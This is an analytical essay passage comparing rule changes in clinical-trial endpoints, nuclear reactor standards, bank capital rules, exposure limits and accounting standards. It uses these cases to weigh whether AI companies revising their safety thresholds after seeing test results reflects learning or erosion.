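*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015, to test whether anyone would correct misreported outcomes. It counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the article declared the change, whatever the reason. Even so, 58 trials had discrepancies, mostly in secondary outcomes. The articles correctly reported 76 per cent of the planned primary outcomes and 55 per cent of the planned secondary ones. They also included 365 new outcomes without identifying them as new.

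The team sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all 31 they received. *The Lancet* published 16 out of 20, after an average delay of 150 days.

The *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that any interested reader could compare the article with the protocol and the registry. That comparison had taken Goldacre's team between one and seven hours per trial. Both journals that rejected every letter also said they lacked the space to report all the planned outcomes, although their articles reported unplanned ones.

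Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* made a better argument, that planned outcomes can turn out to be "suboptimal or wrong" and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". Goldacre and colleagues agreed that researchers may change outcomes and objected only when researchers didn't tell readers. When they added two outcomes to their own study near the end, they declared both in the article.

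Twenty teams of researchers replied to the published letters. In a companion paper, Goldacre and colleagues say several replies asked readers to trust the researchers, for example by stating that they had not meant to manipulate the findings. That may well have been true, but it does not rule out motivated reasoning.

PATHWAY-2, a trial of drugs for treatment-resistant high blood pressure, had a stronger defence. Its investigators said they had published a detailed analysis plan, and registered every endpoint they reported, before anyone learned which patients had received which drug. Goldacre and colleagues answered that the article should still have declared any changes made after the trial began. They also found conflicting lists of the trial's outcomes in different places.

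One side was arguing about whether the change of endpoints was scientifically sound, and the other about whether it was properly disclosed. If the PATHWAY-2 team's account is right, the results could not have guided its choice of endpoints, so the danger in the ten-endpoint calculation does not arise. But readers of the article had no way of knowing that the endpoints had changed.

Better information does not automatically prevent discrepancies between registered and published outcomes. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combined data on 6,314 studies and estimated that between 29 and 37 per cent had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. It also describes an experiment in which journals sent peer reviewers the registry information for the articles under review, with no detectable effect on the number of discrepancies.

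### Who had seen the results?

Evans's main test of a changed endpoint is whether the decision was independent of the trial's own data. In a blinded trial, patients and doctors do not know who is receiving which treatment, and the researchers keep that information hidden until the end. If the researchers change the endpoint before then, and have no idea which group is doing better, they cannot be choosing the new one because it favors their treatment.

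To apply the test, Evans asks where the new information came from, whether anyone had reviewed the trial's interim results, and, most importantly, who decided to change the endpoint. Information from another trial is a more credible reason for a change than something the researchers noticed in their own patients. People who have seen the trial's results should not decide, and that can rule out the committee that monitors the trial for safety. Evans would leave the decision to outside advisers who have seen none of the data.

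Blindness is a matter of degree. A doctor who sees several patients improve may guess that they are on the new drug, even if nobody has run an analysis. Figures that combine both groups can also reveal part of the result, because if nearly everyone in the trial has recovered, the treated patients must be doing well.

Regulators apply much the same principle. The FDA warns that extra analyses can bring back the problem of multiple endpoints unless researchers add them before analysing the data and correct for the extra chances of success. Under ICH E9, the international guidelines on trial statistics, researchers should set their endpoints in advance. Under a later addendum, summarised in *ICH E9 Addendum adopted*, researchers who change the estimand (the exact treatment effect a trial is designed to measure) have to amend the protocol.

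*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which accompanies the main guideline for reporting trials, reprints an example of a change that seems justified. The trial's primary endpoint was death from any cause. During a masked analysis, the monitoring board noticed that fewer patients were dying than expected, so the trial would be too small to give a clear answer. The steering committee kept the original endpoint and added a second primary endpoint, which combined deaths with hospital admissions for heart and circulatory problems. This combined measure was already listed as the trial's first secondary endpoint.

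The reason for this change did not depend on which treatment was winning, since a trial with too few deaths is uninformative whichever treatment is ahead. The committee also kept the old endpoint, so readers could still see how the treatment performed on it. A second endpoint gives the treatment another chance to succeed, but statisticians can correct for that by requiring stronger evidence on each endpoint.

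Critics disputed a similar change in ISCHEMIA, a seven-year heart disease trial. Its primary endpoint was originally cardiovascular death or a non-fatal heart attack. In January 2018, 11 months before the trial was due to finish, the registry entry changed to include resuscitated cardiac arrest and hospital admission for unstable angina or heart failure. A treatment could then succeed by keeping patients out of hospital, even if it prevented no deaths or heart attacks.

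The ISCHEMIA trial's 2012 protocol allowed an independent panel to extend the trial or change the endpoint if the two groups combined had fewer events than expected. But the full protocol appeared in the registry only in February 2018, a month after the endpoint changed. *Downstream Change of the Primary Endpoint in the ISCHEMIA Trial* argues that a longer trial would have made up for the shortage of events without changing the question being studied.

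If the panel saw only combined figures, ISCHEMIA passes the most important part of Evans's test. But a provision for changing the endpoint is much more convincing if it is published before it is used. ISCHEMIA's protocol was published late, so in January an outsider could not have known that the researchers had planned for a change six years earlier.

### How far this carries over to AI thresholds

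The ten-endpoint calculation also applies to safety tests. Suppose Tarn's staff could defend ten versions of their virus test, and a dangerous model had a 5 per cent chance of passing each one by luck. If they chose the version after seeing the scores, the model's chance of getting through would be 40 per cent if the versions were independent, and lower in practice because they would overlap. Choosing the version in advance would keep the chance at 5 per cent.

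The dates of changes, the reasons for them and the old versions of the text are also useful in both fields. The direction of changes is harder to use for AI, because Zhu had only twelve revisions from seven companies, while medical researchers can check whether changes mostly go one way across hundreds of trials.

The comparison is weakest on blinding. Researchers in a drug trial can hide which of the two groups of patients is which, but an AI company has only a model and a score, with nothing to keep hidden once it has run the test. Tarn could fix its threshold before testing a new model, but its staff would know how the previous model scored and would have watched the new one improve during training. Like Evans's doctor, they would have a good idea of the result without a formal analysis.

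AI companies also usually set the threshold, run the test and decide what to do about the result. Drug companies have a similar conflict of interest when they design and pay for their own trials, but they need a regulator's approval to sell the drug. The FDA could refuse to accept heart attacks as a substitute for deaths in the aspirin trial, however good the researchers' reasons were.

A drug trial also ends after a few years and can keep one endpoint throughout, while a safety framework has to cover one model after another. The results from one model may be the best available evidence that the threshold for the next is wrong, and companies could hardly learn from testing if they had to revise thresholds without seeing any results. So an AI company that loosens a threshold after seeing the scores may still be learning, even though it can't offer a drug trial's best defence, which is that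 the change was made without knowledge of the results.

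## Does regulatory capture loosen rules step by step?

A drug company needs a regulator's approval to sell a drug, but this protects patients only if the regulator does not end up serving the company. Social scientists call that danger regulatory capture. An industry can push its regulator into loosening rules one step at a time, but this is hard to prove, because an honest regulator will also loosen rules it finds too strict, and the industry will be just as pleased.

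### What would prove capture

In a 1971 article, the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation, and that it works mainly for their benefit. His examples included occupational licences and state limits on the weight of trucks, which protected established businesses from competitors. People now call this "regulatory capture", although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase in his article.

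Stigler worried about industries that gain rules. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) call the opposite case "corrosive capture": firms get a rule written, applied or enforced less strictly than the law intended or than would serve the public interest. In the book's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter judge that industries now probably push for less regulation considerably more often than they push for more.

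They set a demanding standard of proof. Anyone who alleges capture should first define the public interest clearly enough that others could show the definition to be wrong. The accuser should then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. Finally, the accuser should give evidence that the industry deliberately pushed for the change, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

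A rule that benefits an industry may be a mistake or simply a good rule, so the benefit doesn't prove capture. Motive doesn't prove it either. Carpenter and Moss compare evidence of motive to a murder case in which neighbours heard the victim's son arguing with him a few days earlier. The police should talk to the son, but no court should convict him on that evidence.

Scholars have often accepted weak evidence of capture. In 1892, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the new federal railroad commission. He wrote that the older such a commission got, the more it would see things the railroads' way. Later writers repeatedly quoted this letter as proof that the railroads had captured the commission, but it shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the outcome expected to happen.

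Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard for capture will miss some real cases. It also excludes regulators who may have come to think like an industry without realising, after years of dealing with it, unless firms set out to cause this. A rule can erode without any such plan, so a case that does not meet the standard may still be erosion.

An AI company that revises its own framework has no regulator to capture. The company obviously made the change, but an outsider still has to show that the company's interests caused it rather than the evidence.

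### Two kinds of ratchet

A ratchet is a wheel that can turn only one way, and writers on regulation use the word for one-way shifts toward either more government control or less. The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in 1987 that the American government grows during wars and depressions and never fully shrinks back. Under a "ratchet clause" in a trade agreement, a country that relaxes certain restrictions on foreign companies may not tighten them again.

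In a trade agreement, the treaty itself prevents a country from tightening a rule it has loosened. A series of loosenings is a ratchet in this sense only if something similar prevents tightening. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) faces a milder obstacle. Before it imposes a new requirement on an existing plant, it must generally show that the change will make the plant substantially safer and that the benefit justifies the cost, unless the plant needs the change to be adequately safe. It can offer plants a looser rule without passing that test. Even an unbiased NRC might therefore loosen its rules more often than it tightens them.

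### Ageing reactors

American regulators originally licensed commercial reactors for 40 years. By June 2011, 66 of the country's 104 reactors had received 20-year extensions. That month, a year-long Associated Press investigation found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had kept ageing reactors within safety standards by repeatedly weakening the standards or failing to enforce them.

The first part of the series, CBS News' *U.S. nuke regulators weaken safety rules*, describes a recurring pattern in which equipment falls out of compliance, industry and government study the problem, both conclude that the standard is "unnecessarily conservative", and the NRC loosens it. Several engineers and former regulators independently described the calculations behind these changes as "sharpening the pencil".

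One example is the leak limit for valves meant to hold in radioactive steam during an accident. The general standard allowed each valve to leak up to 11.5 cubic feet an hour. Many plants could not meet it, and in 1999 the NRC let them apply for a combined limit of up to 200 cubic feet an hour for four valves. In 2007, a reactor in Georgia reported leakage of 574 cubic feet an hour.

On these figures, the leakage limit rose about fourfold, since four valves at the old limit would together have leaked 46 cubic feet an hour. The AP says the NRC allowed up to 20 times the original leakage, but it may have compared the new limit for four valves with the old limit for one.

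The NRC's reasons are easiest to check for the steel vessel that holds the reactor core. Radiation slowly makes the steel brittle. In some accidents, cold water rushes into the hot vessel, and the sudden cooling could drive an existing flaw through the wall. Engineers track the damage with a reference temperature, roughly the temperature below which the steel becomes brittle. It rises as the damage builds up. The NRC limited it to 270°F (132°C) for most of the vessel and 300°F (149°C) for the welds that run around it. A plant that expected to exceed these limits had to slow or repair the damage, or show by a separate analysis that it could still run safely.

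In 2010, the NRC gave plants the option of following a new rule with higher limits. According to the AP, this put the limit 78 per cent above the original, after an earlier increase of 50 per cent. The NRC did loosen the limit, but those percentages mean little because zero on the Fahrenheit scale is arbitrary. Going from 200°F to 300°F is a 50 per cent increase, but the same change in Celsius is a 60 per cent increase.

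NRC's *Technical Basis for Revision of the Pressurized Thermal Shock (PTS) Screening Limit* (2007) gives the engineering case. The 1980s analysis had assumed that the whole vessel was made of its most brittle material, that all of it had received the highest radiation dose found anywhere on its inner surface, and that every flaw was on that surface. The new study modelled three reactors in detail and checked whether five others differed in ways that mattered. It estimated that even after 60 years of operation, the chance of a crack through the vessel wall would be at most 2 in 100 million per year.

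The NRC study also recommended a stricter safety target. The old temperature limits corresponded to 5 such cracks per million years of reactor operation, and the new ones correspond to 1. The NRC therefore loosened the temperature limit while tightening the limit on risk. Someone who counted only changes to the temperature limit would record a loosening and miss the stricter limit on risk.

There is still some reason for suspicion. Three reactors were within 2°F of the old limits, and some plants were using expensive fuel arrangements to stay below them. Before the study began, NRC staff believed it would "most likely provide strong justification for substantially relaxing these limits". The old assumptions were crude, so the staff may have been right. But people who look for faults in an inconvenient standard often find real ones, and nobody was looking as hard for reasons to tighten this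 one.

Every public comment on the draft rule came from the industry, but the NRC turned down two of the industry's main requests in *Alternate Fracture Toughness Requirements for Protection Against Pressurized Thermal Shock Events* (2010). The industry wanted to drop a check that compared test samples of each vessel's steel with the general prediction. The NRC kept the check, made it more thorough, and then refused to remove one of the additions. It also required plants using the new limits to confirm by ultrasound that their vessels had no more flaws than the study assumed. It agreed to let plants adjust those results for measurement error, but only by a method it had approved.

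NRC (2011) responded to the AP that it changes standards only when safety remains acceptable, and that it sometimes strengthens them. It also said it makes important safety decisions "without regard for potential economic impacts on plant operators". That is hard to reconcile with the summary of its 2010 rule, which lists a lighter burden on plants among the benefits. The NRC could reply that it considers cost only once it is satisfied about safety.

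*News you can't use*, an editorial from the American Nuclear Society, a professional body, attributes every reinterpretation of the rules to learning. It says early rules were extremely conservative, which may have made sense for a new technology, and that the NRC revised them as experience accumulated. Applying that explanation to every reinterpretation is sweeping, given that the critics the AP cited included a retired NRC engineer and a serving member of one of the agency's advisory committees.

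The Nuclear Energy Institute (2011), the industry's lobby group, called the AP's reporting selective and misleading. In CJR's *A Frustrating AP Series on Nuclear Safety* (2011), a more independent critic, a former investigative reporter, also thought the series relied too heavily on alarming quotations. But she thought the material contained a solid story about how the NRC had accepted lower standards over time to keep reactors running because the country had no good replacement for them. That would have been strategic adaptation if the NRC had acknowledged this openly, but it denied that economics played any part.

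The vessel rule does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. The target of one crack per million reactor-years clearly defines what the public needs, and the new limits meet it according to the published analysis. A critic would have to find a serious error in that analysis or argue for a stricter target. The evidence for capture looks stronger for the valves, because plants were already breaking the old limit when the NRC relaxed it, and the AP reports no engineering case for the new one. But the AP's reporters were looking for loosened rules and did not count the ones the NRC had tightened, so their series cannot show whether the rules became looser or stricter overall.

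### Bank capital

Banks lend mostly money they have borrowed, including their customers' deposits. The rest, called capital, belongs to the shareholders and absorbs losses. A bank with $100 of assets and $5 of capital can lose $5 before it owes more than it owns. Regulators set a minimum level of capital, and bankers usually want a lower one because capital costs them more than borrowed money.

Dagher (2018), in *Regulatory Cycles*, studied financial rules and supervision in ten booms and crashes, from the South Sea Bubble of 1720 to the Spanish housing crash of the late 2000s. Governments tended to loosen them during the boom and tighten them after the crash. The South Sea Bubble led to a British law against forming joint-stock companies without Parliament's approval. Parliament repealed the law about a century later, under intense lobbying, at the height of the next bubble, which burst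 the same year. In the United States, the budget of the main stock market regulator stopped growing in real terms during the dot-com boom, then grew greatly after the crash.

Sweden in the 1990s fits the pattern least well. It lifted decades-old banking restrictions, but its supervision did not weaken during the boom that followed.

Dagher chose only booms that ended in famous crashes, so the study cannot show how often governments loosen rules in a boom without causing harm. Dagher also takes no position on how strict the rules should be. Some scholars regard certain post-crisis rules as knee-jerk reactions. If they are right, loosening those rules later might be a sensible correction.

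The cycle could also have causes other than lobbying. Aizenman, in *Financial Crisis and the Paradox of Under and Overregulation*, models voters who revise their estimate of the danger as probability theory requires. Each calm spell lowers that estimate, so they want less regulation, just as a company can honestly relax its rules after several quiet years. In the *Regulatory Cycles* model (Almasi, Dagher and Prato, 2022), elections alone produce a wasteful cycle, because competent politicians take risks with regulation to show voters their competence.

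The United States tightened its financial rules sharply after the 2008 crisis, and within a decade it was loosening some of them. A 2018 column in ProMarket related Dagher's cycle to a Senate vote to ease rules for small and mid-sized banks. The bill became law that May. Silicon Valley Bank, one of the banks it helped, failed in March 2023. In its own review, the Federal Reserve blamed the failure partly on weaker rules and supervision and partly on the bank's managers.

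The largest US banks got their own relief in 2025, through a change to the enhanced supplementary leverage ratio. Unlike most capital rules, a leverage ratio doesn't require more capital for riskier assets, so a bank needs as much capital for a US government bond as for a loan of the same size to a struggling business. Since 2018, the largest banking groups had needed capital worth 5 per cent of their assets and other exposures, and their main banking subsidiaries had needed 6 per cent. In November 2025, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced both figures with 3 per cent plus half of an existing surcharge, which depends on how much damage the group's failure would do to the world's financial system. For the subsidiaries, they capped the addition at 1 percentage point.

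A subsidiary that buys $100 billion of government bonds therefore needs at most $4 billion of capital for them under this rule, instead of $6 billion. When the regulators proposed the change, they estimated it would lower the parent groups' required capital by only about 1 per cent, because other rules would still apply. They estimated a reduction of about $210 billion, or more than a quarter, for the subsidiaries.

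The main argument for the 2025 change concerns the market for government bonds. Big banks act as middlemen in that market, and a strict leverage ratio makes this low-profit business expensive. It can also push banks towards riskier assets, which earn more and need no more capital under the ratio. In March 2020, investors rushed to sell government bonds and dealers struggled to absorb them. The Federal Reserve bought vast amounts of the bonds and temporarily excluded them from the ratio. Supporters also argue that a leverage ratio should be a backstop, not the rule that usually determines how much capital a bank holds.

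Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who voted against the proposal, doubted it would do much for the bond market in a crisis. He expected banks to use the freed capital to pay shareholders and pursue more profitable business, and he warned that the banks' subsidiaries would be more likely to fail. Critics can also point out that a rule that ignores risk is useful because regulators misjudge risk. Silicon Valley Bank, for example, got into trouble largely because its government-backed bonds lost value when interest rates rose.

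The Federal Reserve and another regulator proposed almost the same formula in 2018, two years before the trouble in the bond market. That trouble looks like the kind of evidence that would justify learning, but it cannot be why they first wanted the change. They did not invent a reason afterwards, though, since they had already argued in 2018 that the ratio should be a backstop. The change also goes beyond the bond market problem, because it lowers the requirement for every asset. Regulators could have exempted only government bonds, as they did in 2020, but banks would then have needed no capital under this rule against losses like Silicon Valley Bank's.

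Banks lobbied for a lower ratio for years, but the effect of their lobbying is hard to show. In March 2021, the Federal Reserve let the temporary exemption expire even though the banks wanted to keep it, and some officials who supported the later change had worried about the bond market for their own reasons. People also disagree about whether the public benefits more from extra capital in the subsidiaries or extra trading in government bonds. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, capture is possible here but unproven.

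### Rules that only got stricter

Some of the best-known successes in public health came from changing a rule repeatedly in one direction, so a one-way run is not suspicious in itself. In the 1960s, American doctors generally worried about a child's lead exposure once it reached 60 micrograms per decilitre of blood. Health authorities lowered the level that called for action to 40 around 1970, 30 in 1975, 25 in 1985, 10 in 1991, 5 in 2012 and 3.5 in 2021, and never raised it.

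Much of this was learning. Doctors first knew lead poisoning as a disease of seizures, brain damage and death. In 1979, Herbert Needleman and colleagues reported that children with more lead in their baby teeth did worse on intelligence tests, even without obvious symptoms. In 2005, Bruce Lanphear and colleagues combined data on 1,333 children from several countries. An increase in blood lead from 2.4 to 10 micrograms per deciliter was associated with a loss of 3.9 IQ points, and a further increase from 10 to 20 with a loss of 1.9. Much of the harm occurred at levels that doctors had once considered safe.

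The discoveries came in this order because high doses cause harm that any doctor can see, while the effects of low doses show up only in careful comparisons with children who have had even less exposure. In the late 1970s, the average young American child had about 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, so there were few children with low exposure to compare against. As leaded petrol and paint disappeared, researchers could study the effects of lower doses.

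The last two reductions have a different explanation. In 2012, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention began to set the level so that about 2.5 per cent of American children aged one to five would be above it. It did so partly because researchers had found no safe level of lead. The new figure identifies the most exposed children rather than the point where harm begins, so it falls whenever children's exposure falls, even if nobody learns anything new about lead. The agency lowered the level to 3.5 by applying this formula to newer blood tests.

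Industry influence may also have made the starting point too lenient. Robert Kehoe, the leading American authority on lead from the 1920s to the 1960s, ran a laboratory that depended on money from companies that made leaded petrol. He taught that lead was a natural part of the body and harmless below a threshold. In 1965, the geochemist Clair Patterson answered that people's "normal" levels were already far above natural ones. To the extent that Kehoe's work delayed stricter rules, later tightening undid the effects of something like early capture. It is hard to say how much of the tightening this explains, because doctors who knew only severe poisoning might have chosen a high limit anyway.

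Radiation limits fell in much the same way, with less sign of industry influence at the start. In 1934, an international committee recommended a limit for X-ray workers of roughly 500 millisieverts a year in modern units. People receive about 2 or 3 millisieverts a year from natural sources. The international limit fell to about 150 in 1950, 50 later that decade and an average of 20 in 1990.

The early committees mainly wanted to prevent burns and other visible injuries, and believed smaller doses did little harm. In the 1950s, geneticists warned about inherited mutations. By the 1980s, researchers had recalculated the doses received by survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and counted more cancers among them, which raised the estimated risk considerably. Many members of the early committees were radiologists and physicists who worked with radiation themselves, so their lenient limits look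 more like a result of ignorance than of capture.

The United States did not follow the last reduction and kept its limit for workers at 50 millisieverts. The reductions also may not continue. The limits are largely based on the assumption that even the smallest dose carries some risk, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider that assumption.

Changes to lead and radiation limits went against the interests of the companies they restricted, whereas loosening an AI framework usually saves its maker money. This distinction is fair, but it concerns the motive for the changes rather than their direction, and motive alone proves little. Some groups also gain from tighter rules. Carpenter and Moss note that unions or activists can move a rule away from the public interest too, if they value safety or the environment more highly than the public does.

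The lead and radiation runs are credible because most of their steps rested on a specific discovery that other scientists could check, and because there was a reason to expect the discoveries to support changes in the same direction. A run of loosenings can meet the same test. The NRC's vessel rule comes fairly close, because the agency published its old, crude assumptions and the calculations that replaced them.

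The history of lead is also a reason to ask who made the first rule and what they wanted. Industry influence can make a first rule too lenient, but public fear or political pressure can make one too strict, and the regulator then has good reason to keep loosening it. AI companies wrote their own first frameworks, so they can't easily blame an overzealous regulator for making them too strict. They may have been deliberately cautious, but they also made many of their strictest promises before any of their models came near the thresholds, when those promises required very little of them.

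## Do accounting standards drift towards what companies want?

Accounting standards have moved towards what companies wanted several times, usually when the companies had politicians on their side. They have also moved back, often after a scandal or a crisis. Unlike AI companies, which write their own safety commitments, these companies have to lobby the people who write the standards, and that leaves a record of letters, votes and dissents.

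American securities law lets the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set accounting standards for listed companies. The SEC generally leaves this to the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private body of accounting experts (Lyke and Shorter 2005, *Stock Options*). The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), a private body in London, sets the standards that listed companies use in the European Union and many other places. Politicians can interfere with both boards' standards, since Congress can override the FASB and the EU can omit parts of an international standard when adopting it.

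Companies lobby the boards because a change of standard can immediately raise or lower their reported profits. Banks also lobby because regulators calculate a bank's capital largely from its accounts, so a rule that delays the reporting of a loss can keep a weak bank above the legal minimum.

### Stock options

A stock option gives an employee the right to buy shares later at a price fixed today. Suppose a company gives an engineer options on 1,000 shares at $50, the current price. If the shares reach $80 she can make $30,000, and if they fall she loses nothing. Investors pay cash for similar rights. Yet under the American rule of 1972, the company generally recorded a cost equal to the difference between the market price and the option price on the day of the grant, which here was zero.

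In June 1993, the FASB proposed that companies estimate what the options were worth and count that as an expense. If the engineer's options were worth $15 a share, the company would report a $15,000 expense, spread over the period she had to work to earn them.

The SEC Historical Society's *"Worthless" Stock Options* describes what followed as perhaps the most stressful period in the history of accounting standards. Silicon Valley workers held protest rallies, and the six largest accounting firms wrote a joint letter of concern. In 1994, the Senate voted 88 to 9 to urge the FASB to keep the existing treatment, according to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 98*. Arthur Levitt, the SEC's chairman, had supported the board but now advised it to back down for the sake of its future.

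The board gave way that December. Its final standard, issued in October 1995, let companies keep the old method if they added a footnote showing what their profit would have been under the new one. FASB (1995) said it had chosen disclosure to end a divisive debate, "not because it believes that solution is the best way" to improve accounting. It did not want the retreat to look like an endorsement of its opponents' arguments, so it explained why it rejected some of them, such as the claim that these options have no value when a company grants them. Two of the board's seven members dissented, partly because they thought a threat to the board was a bad reason to weaken a standard.

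The FASB gave up the rule without changing its opinion of it. If the board had engaged in motivated reasoning, it would have adopted the companies' arguments. It retreated under pressure, as in erosion, but it was as open about this as a company engaged in strategic adaptation should be.

The 1995 standard was stricter than the 1972 rule, because it added a footnote requirement, but looser than the proposal it came from. Someone comparing only the final standards would miss that retreat. An AI company could weaken a draft framework in the same way before anyone outside had seen it.

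Nearly all companies kept the old method until the accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere in the early 2000s. Some then voluntarily began to count options as an expense to make their accounts more credible, and the FASB proposed its rule again. The board received more than 6,500 comment letters, according to the Journal of Accountancy, compared with fewer than 100 for a typical proposal. In July 2004, the House of Representatives passed a bill to restrict the expense to options for top executives. But this time the SEC supported the board, which made the expense compulsory that December.

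The investment bank Bear Stearns estimated that the rule would have cut the reported 2003 profits of companies in the Nasdaq 100, an index full of technology firms, by 44 per cent. The effect on share prices seems to have been much smaller. Shares in 335 companies that chose to count options in 2003 did about as well as the rest of the market, according to a study cited by Lyke and Shorter.

The critics' prediction that companies would grant fewer options was better supported. In a 2005 survey, three-quarters of senior executives said they were cutting back or already had, mostly on grants to ordinary employees. Levitt told CFO magazine that urging the FASB to back down was "the biggest mistake I made" at the SEC.

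### Relief for banks in 2008 and 2009

Suppose a bank paid $100 million for mortgage bonds, and frightened investors will now pay only $70 million for them. Under fair-value accounting, also called mark-to-market, the bank reports a $30 million loss even if the homeowners are still paying. If it can instead value the bonds at roughly what it paid, it reports a loss only when it has reason to think borrowers will not pay in full. Which method applies depends on how the bank has classified the bonds. Bonds held for trading are reported at fair value, and until October 2008 international rules barred banks from moving them out of that category.

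On 13 October 2008, during the financial crisis, the IASB began to allow such moves in "rare circumstances", and IASB (2008) gave the collapse of the markets as a possible example. Banks that acted by the end of October could backdate the change to 1 July, so they could see which prices had already fallen before choosing which losses to leave out.

The board normally publishes a draft for comment, but this time it voted 11 to 2 to go straight to publication. According to the meeting notes in IAS Plus' *Reclassification of Financial Instruments Under IAS 39*, the board's chairman, David Tweedie, called the immediate issue political. European finance ministers had demanded six days before the announcement that their banks get the same treatment as American ones. Tweedie later told British MPs that the European Commission had been about to write its own exemption, without proper controls or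 disclosure. CFO quotes him describing "a blunt threat to blow the organization away" and reports that he considered resigning.

The comparison with American banks had some merit, since US rules already allowed these moves in rare circumstances. But one IASB member pointed out that American companies seldom made them, because the US rules for writing down damaged assets discouraged it. The IASB allowed the moves without adopting those write-down rules. IAS Plus' *EC asks IASB to amend IAS 39* (2008) reports that the Commission asked for three more changes two weeks later, including one the board had rejected when it approved the first change.

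*Asset Reclassifications and Bank Recapitalization During the Financial Crisis* examines who used the relief, in a sample of 302 banks from 39 countries. In 2008, 124 of them reclassified assets, which raised regulatory capital at 82 of them by about €19.1 billion in total. The sample's banks received €107.8 billion in government support. Banks with little capital to spare were about 19 percentage points more likely to use the relief than otherwise similar banks with more capital.

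A weak bank might also have wanted to report a better profit, or might have thought that market prices were wrong. To separate these motives, the researchers compared countries. Some already ignored part or all of the unrealised losses on a certain class of assets when they calculated a bank's capital, so moving those assets there helped a bank's capital less. Among banks that used the relief, those in such countries were roughly 17 to 26 percentage points less likely to move those assets.

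This is better evidence of motive than the direction of a change, because the benefit varied while the accounting arguments were the same everywhere. But it concerns only the banks that used the option, whereas the IASB's motive seems to have been to survive.

The relief had mostly gone by 2009, when banks could no longer backdate reclassifications and reclassifying added only about €0.5 billion to the sample's capital. Over the following years, banks that had used the relief had worse credit ratings, and their share prices recovered more slowly. The researchers do not claim that the relief caused this, and banks that were already weak were more likely to use it.

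In the United States, the pressure came from Congress. At a hearing on 12 March 2009, Representative Gary Ackerman told FASB chairman Robert Herz, "If you don't act, we will." Herz answered, "I've heard you very clearly," according to ThinkAdvisor's *Lawmakers Grill FASB Chairman* (2009).

The board voted three weeks later, as Journal of Accountancy's *FASB Approves New Mark-to-Market Guidance* (2009) reports. It gave companies a procedure for deciding whether a market had become inactive and its prices came from distressed sales. If so, they could rely more on their own estimates. By 3 votes to 2, the board also let companies keep out of their profits the part of a lasting fall in a bond's value that did not come from expected non-payment. A third change tightened the rules by making companies publish certain fair-value estimates every quarter instead of every year.

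The Wall Street Journal found that 31 financial firms and trade groups spent $27.6 million in the first quarter of 2009 lobbying on this rule and other issues. They also directed $286,000 in campaign contributions to members of a key committee. ProPublica's *Big Contribs to Congress Paid Off for Banks* reports that the new guidance raised first-quarter earnings at some banks.

The old rule had a fault. Representative Paul Kanjorski, who chaired the hearing published as the House Committee on Financial Services' *Mark-to-Market Accounting* (2009), gave the example of the Federal Home Loan Bank of Atlanta. It had to report a loss of $87.3 million on three securities, though it expected to lose $44,000 on them, starting in about 15 years. If the bank's forecast was right, the reported figure was absurd. But many banks had badly underestimated their mortgage losses, which is a reason not to rely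 on their forecasts. Kanjorski also complained that fair value makes economic swings worse. That would apply to booms too, when rising prices inflate profits, yet the two main changes dealt only with falling markets.

Politicians also had reasons other than lobbying to get involved. Bischof, Daske and Sextroh (2018), in *Why Do Politicians Intervene in Accounting Regulation*, studied the 139 members of the House who commented publicly on fair value in 2008 or 2009. In October 2008, the strongest support for relaxing the rules came from the most conservative members, who saw it as a way to help banks without a bailout. Ties to the financial industry explained much more of the support in spring 2009, after the bailout had passed.

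### Expected losses

After the crisis, both boards tightened the rules on bad loans. Under the old rule, a bank could record a loss only when there was evidence that it had already occurred, such as missed payments. Critics said this made banks recognise losses too late. The IASB replaced the rule in 2014, effective from 2018, and the FASB did so in 2016, effective from 2020 for large listed companies.

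Suppose a bank lends $100 million for five years and expects to lose $1 million of it each year. Under the old rules, it recorded no loss on the first day. Leaving interest aside, it now records $1 million under the international standard, which starts with losses from defaults expected over the next 12 months. Under the American standard, it records $5 million, the losses expected over the whole life of the loans. The international standard also switches to lifetime losses if a loan becomes much riskier.

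The new standards make banks report losses earlier, but they depend more on the banks' own forecasts. The old demand for evidence was meant to stop banks from setting aside too much in good years, since a bank can use the surplus to hide trouble in bad ones. In 1998, the SEC made the American bank SunTrust restate its profits upwards for this reason. A critic worried about managers' discretion could therefore call the reform a loosening.

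Less than three months after the American standard took effect, the pandemic arrived and Congress let banks postpone it. The European Central Bank, meanwhile, recommended that banks use optimistic scenarios in their estimates. The American delay was temporary, and the standard remained in place.

### Goodwill

Some of the most cited evidence of corporate influence concerns a change that was not clearly a loosening or a tightening. If a company pays $10 billion for a business with net assets worth $4 billion, accountants call the other $6 billion goodwill. Until 2001, American companies had to write goodwill off over at most 40 years, or at least $150 million a year in this example. In some mergers they could avoid this by "pooling", which meant combining the two companies' books so that no goodwill appeared.

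The FASB proposed to abolish pooling, partly because the SEC thought companies were misusing it. In 2001 it abolished pooling but also ended the yearly charge for goodwill. Companies now had to write goodwill down only when its estimated value had fallen. That estimate depends partly on what managers plan to do with the business, so outsiders cannot easily check it.

Ramanna (2007), in *The Implications of Unverifiable Fair-Value Accounting*, argued that the evidence fits a concession to political pressure. Companies that wanted to keep pooling were linked through political contributions to the members of Congress who were pressing the FASB. According to Bischof and colleagues, 43 members sided with these companies.

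Skinner (2008), in *Discussion of "The implications of unverifiable fair-value accounting"*, called the evidence novel but raised concerns about the main conclusion. One difficulty is that companies had an obvious reason to want the yearly charge gone, whether or not they also wanted an estimate that nobody could check. The board also had a legitimate reason to drop it, since a fixed charge over 40 years gives little information about what a business is worth. And large companies give money to many politicians, so a link through contributions does not show that the money changed anyone's position.

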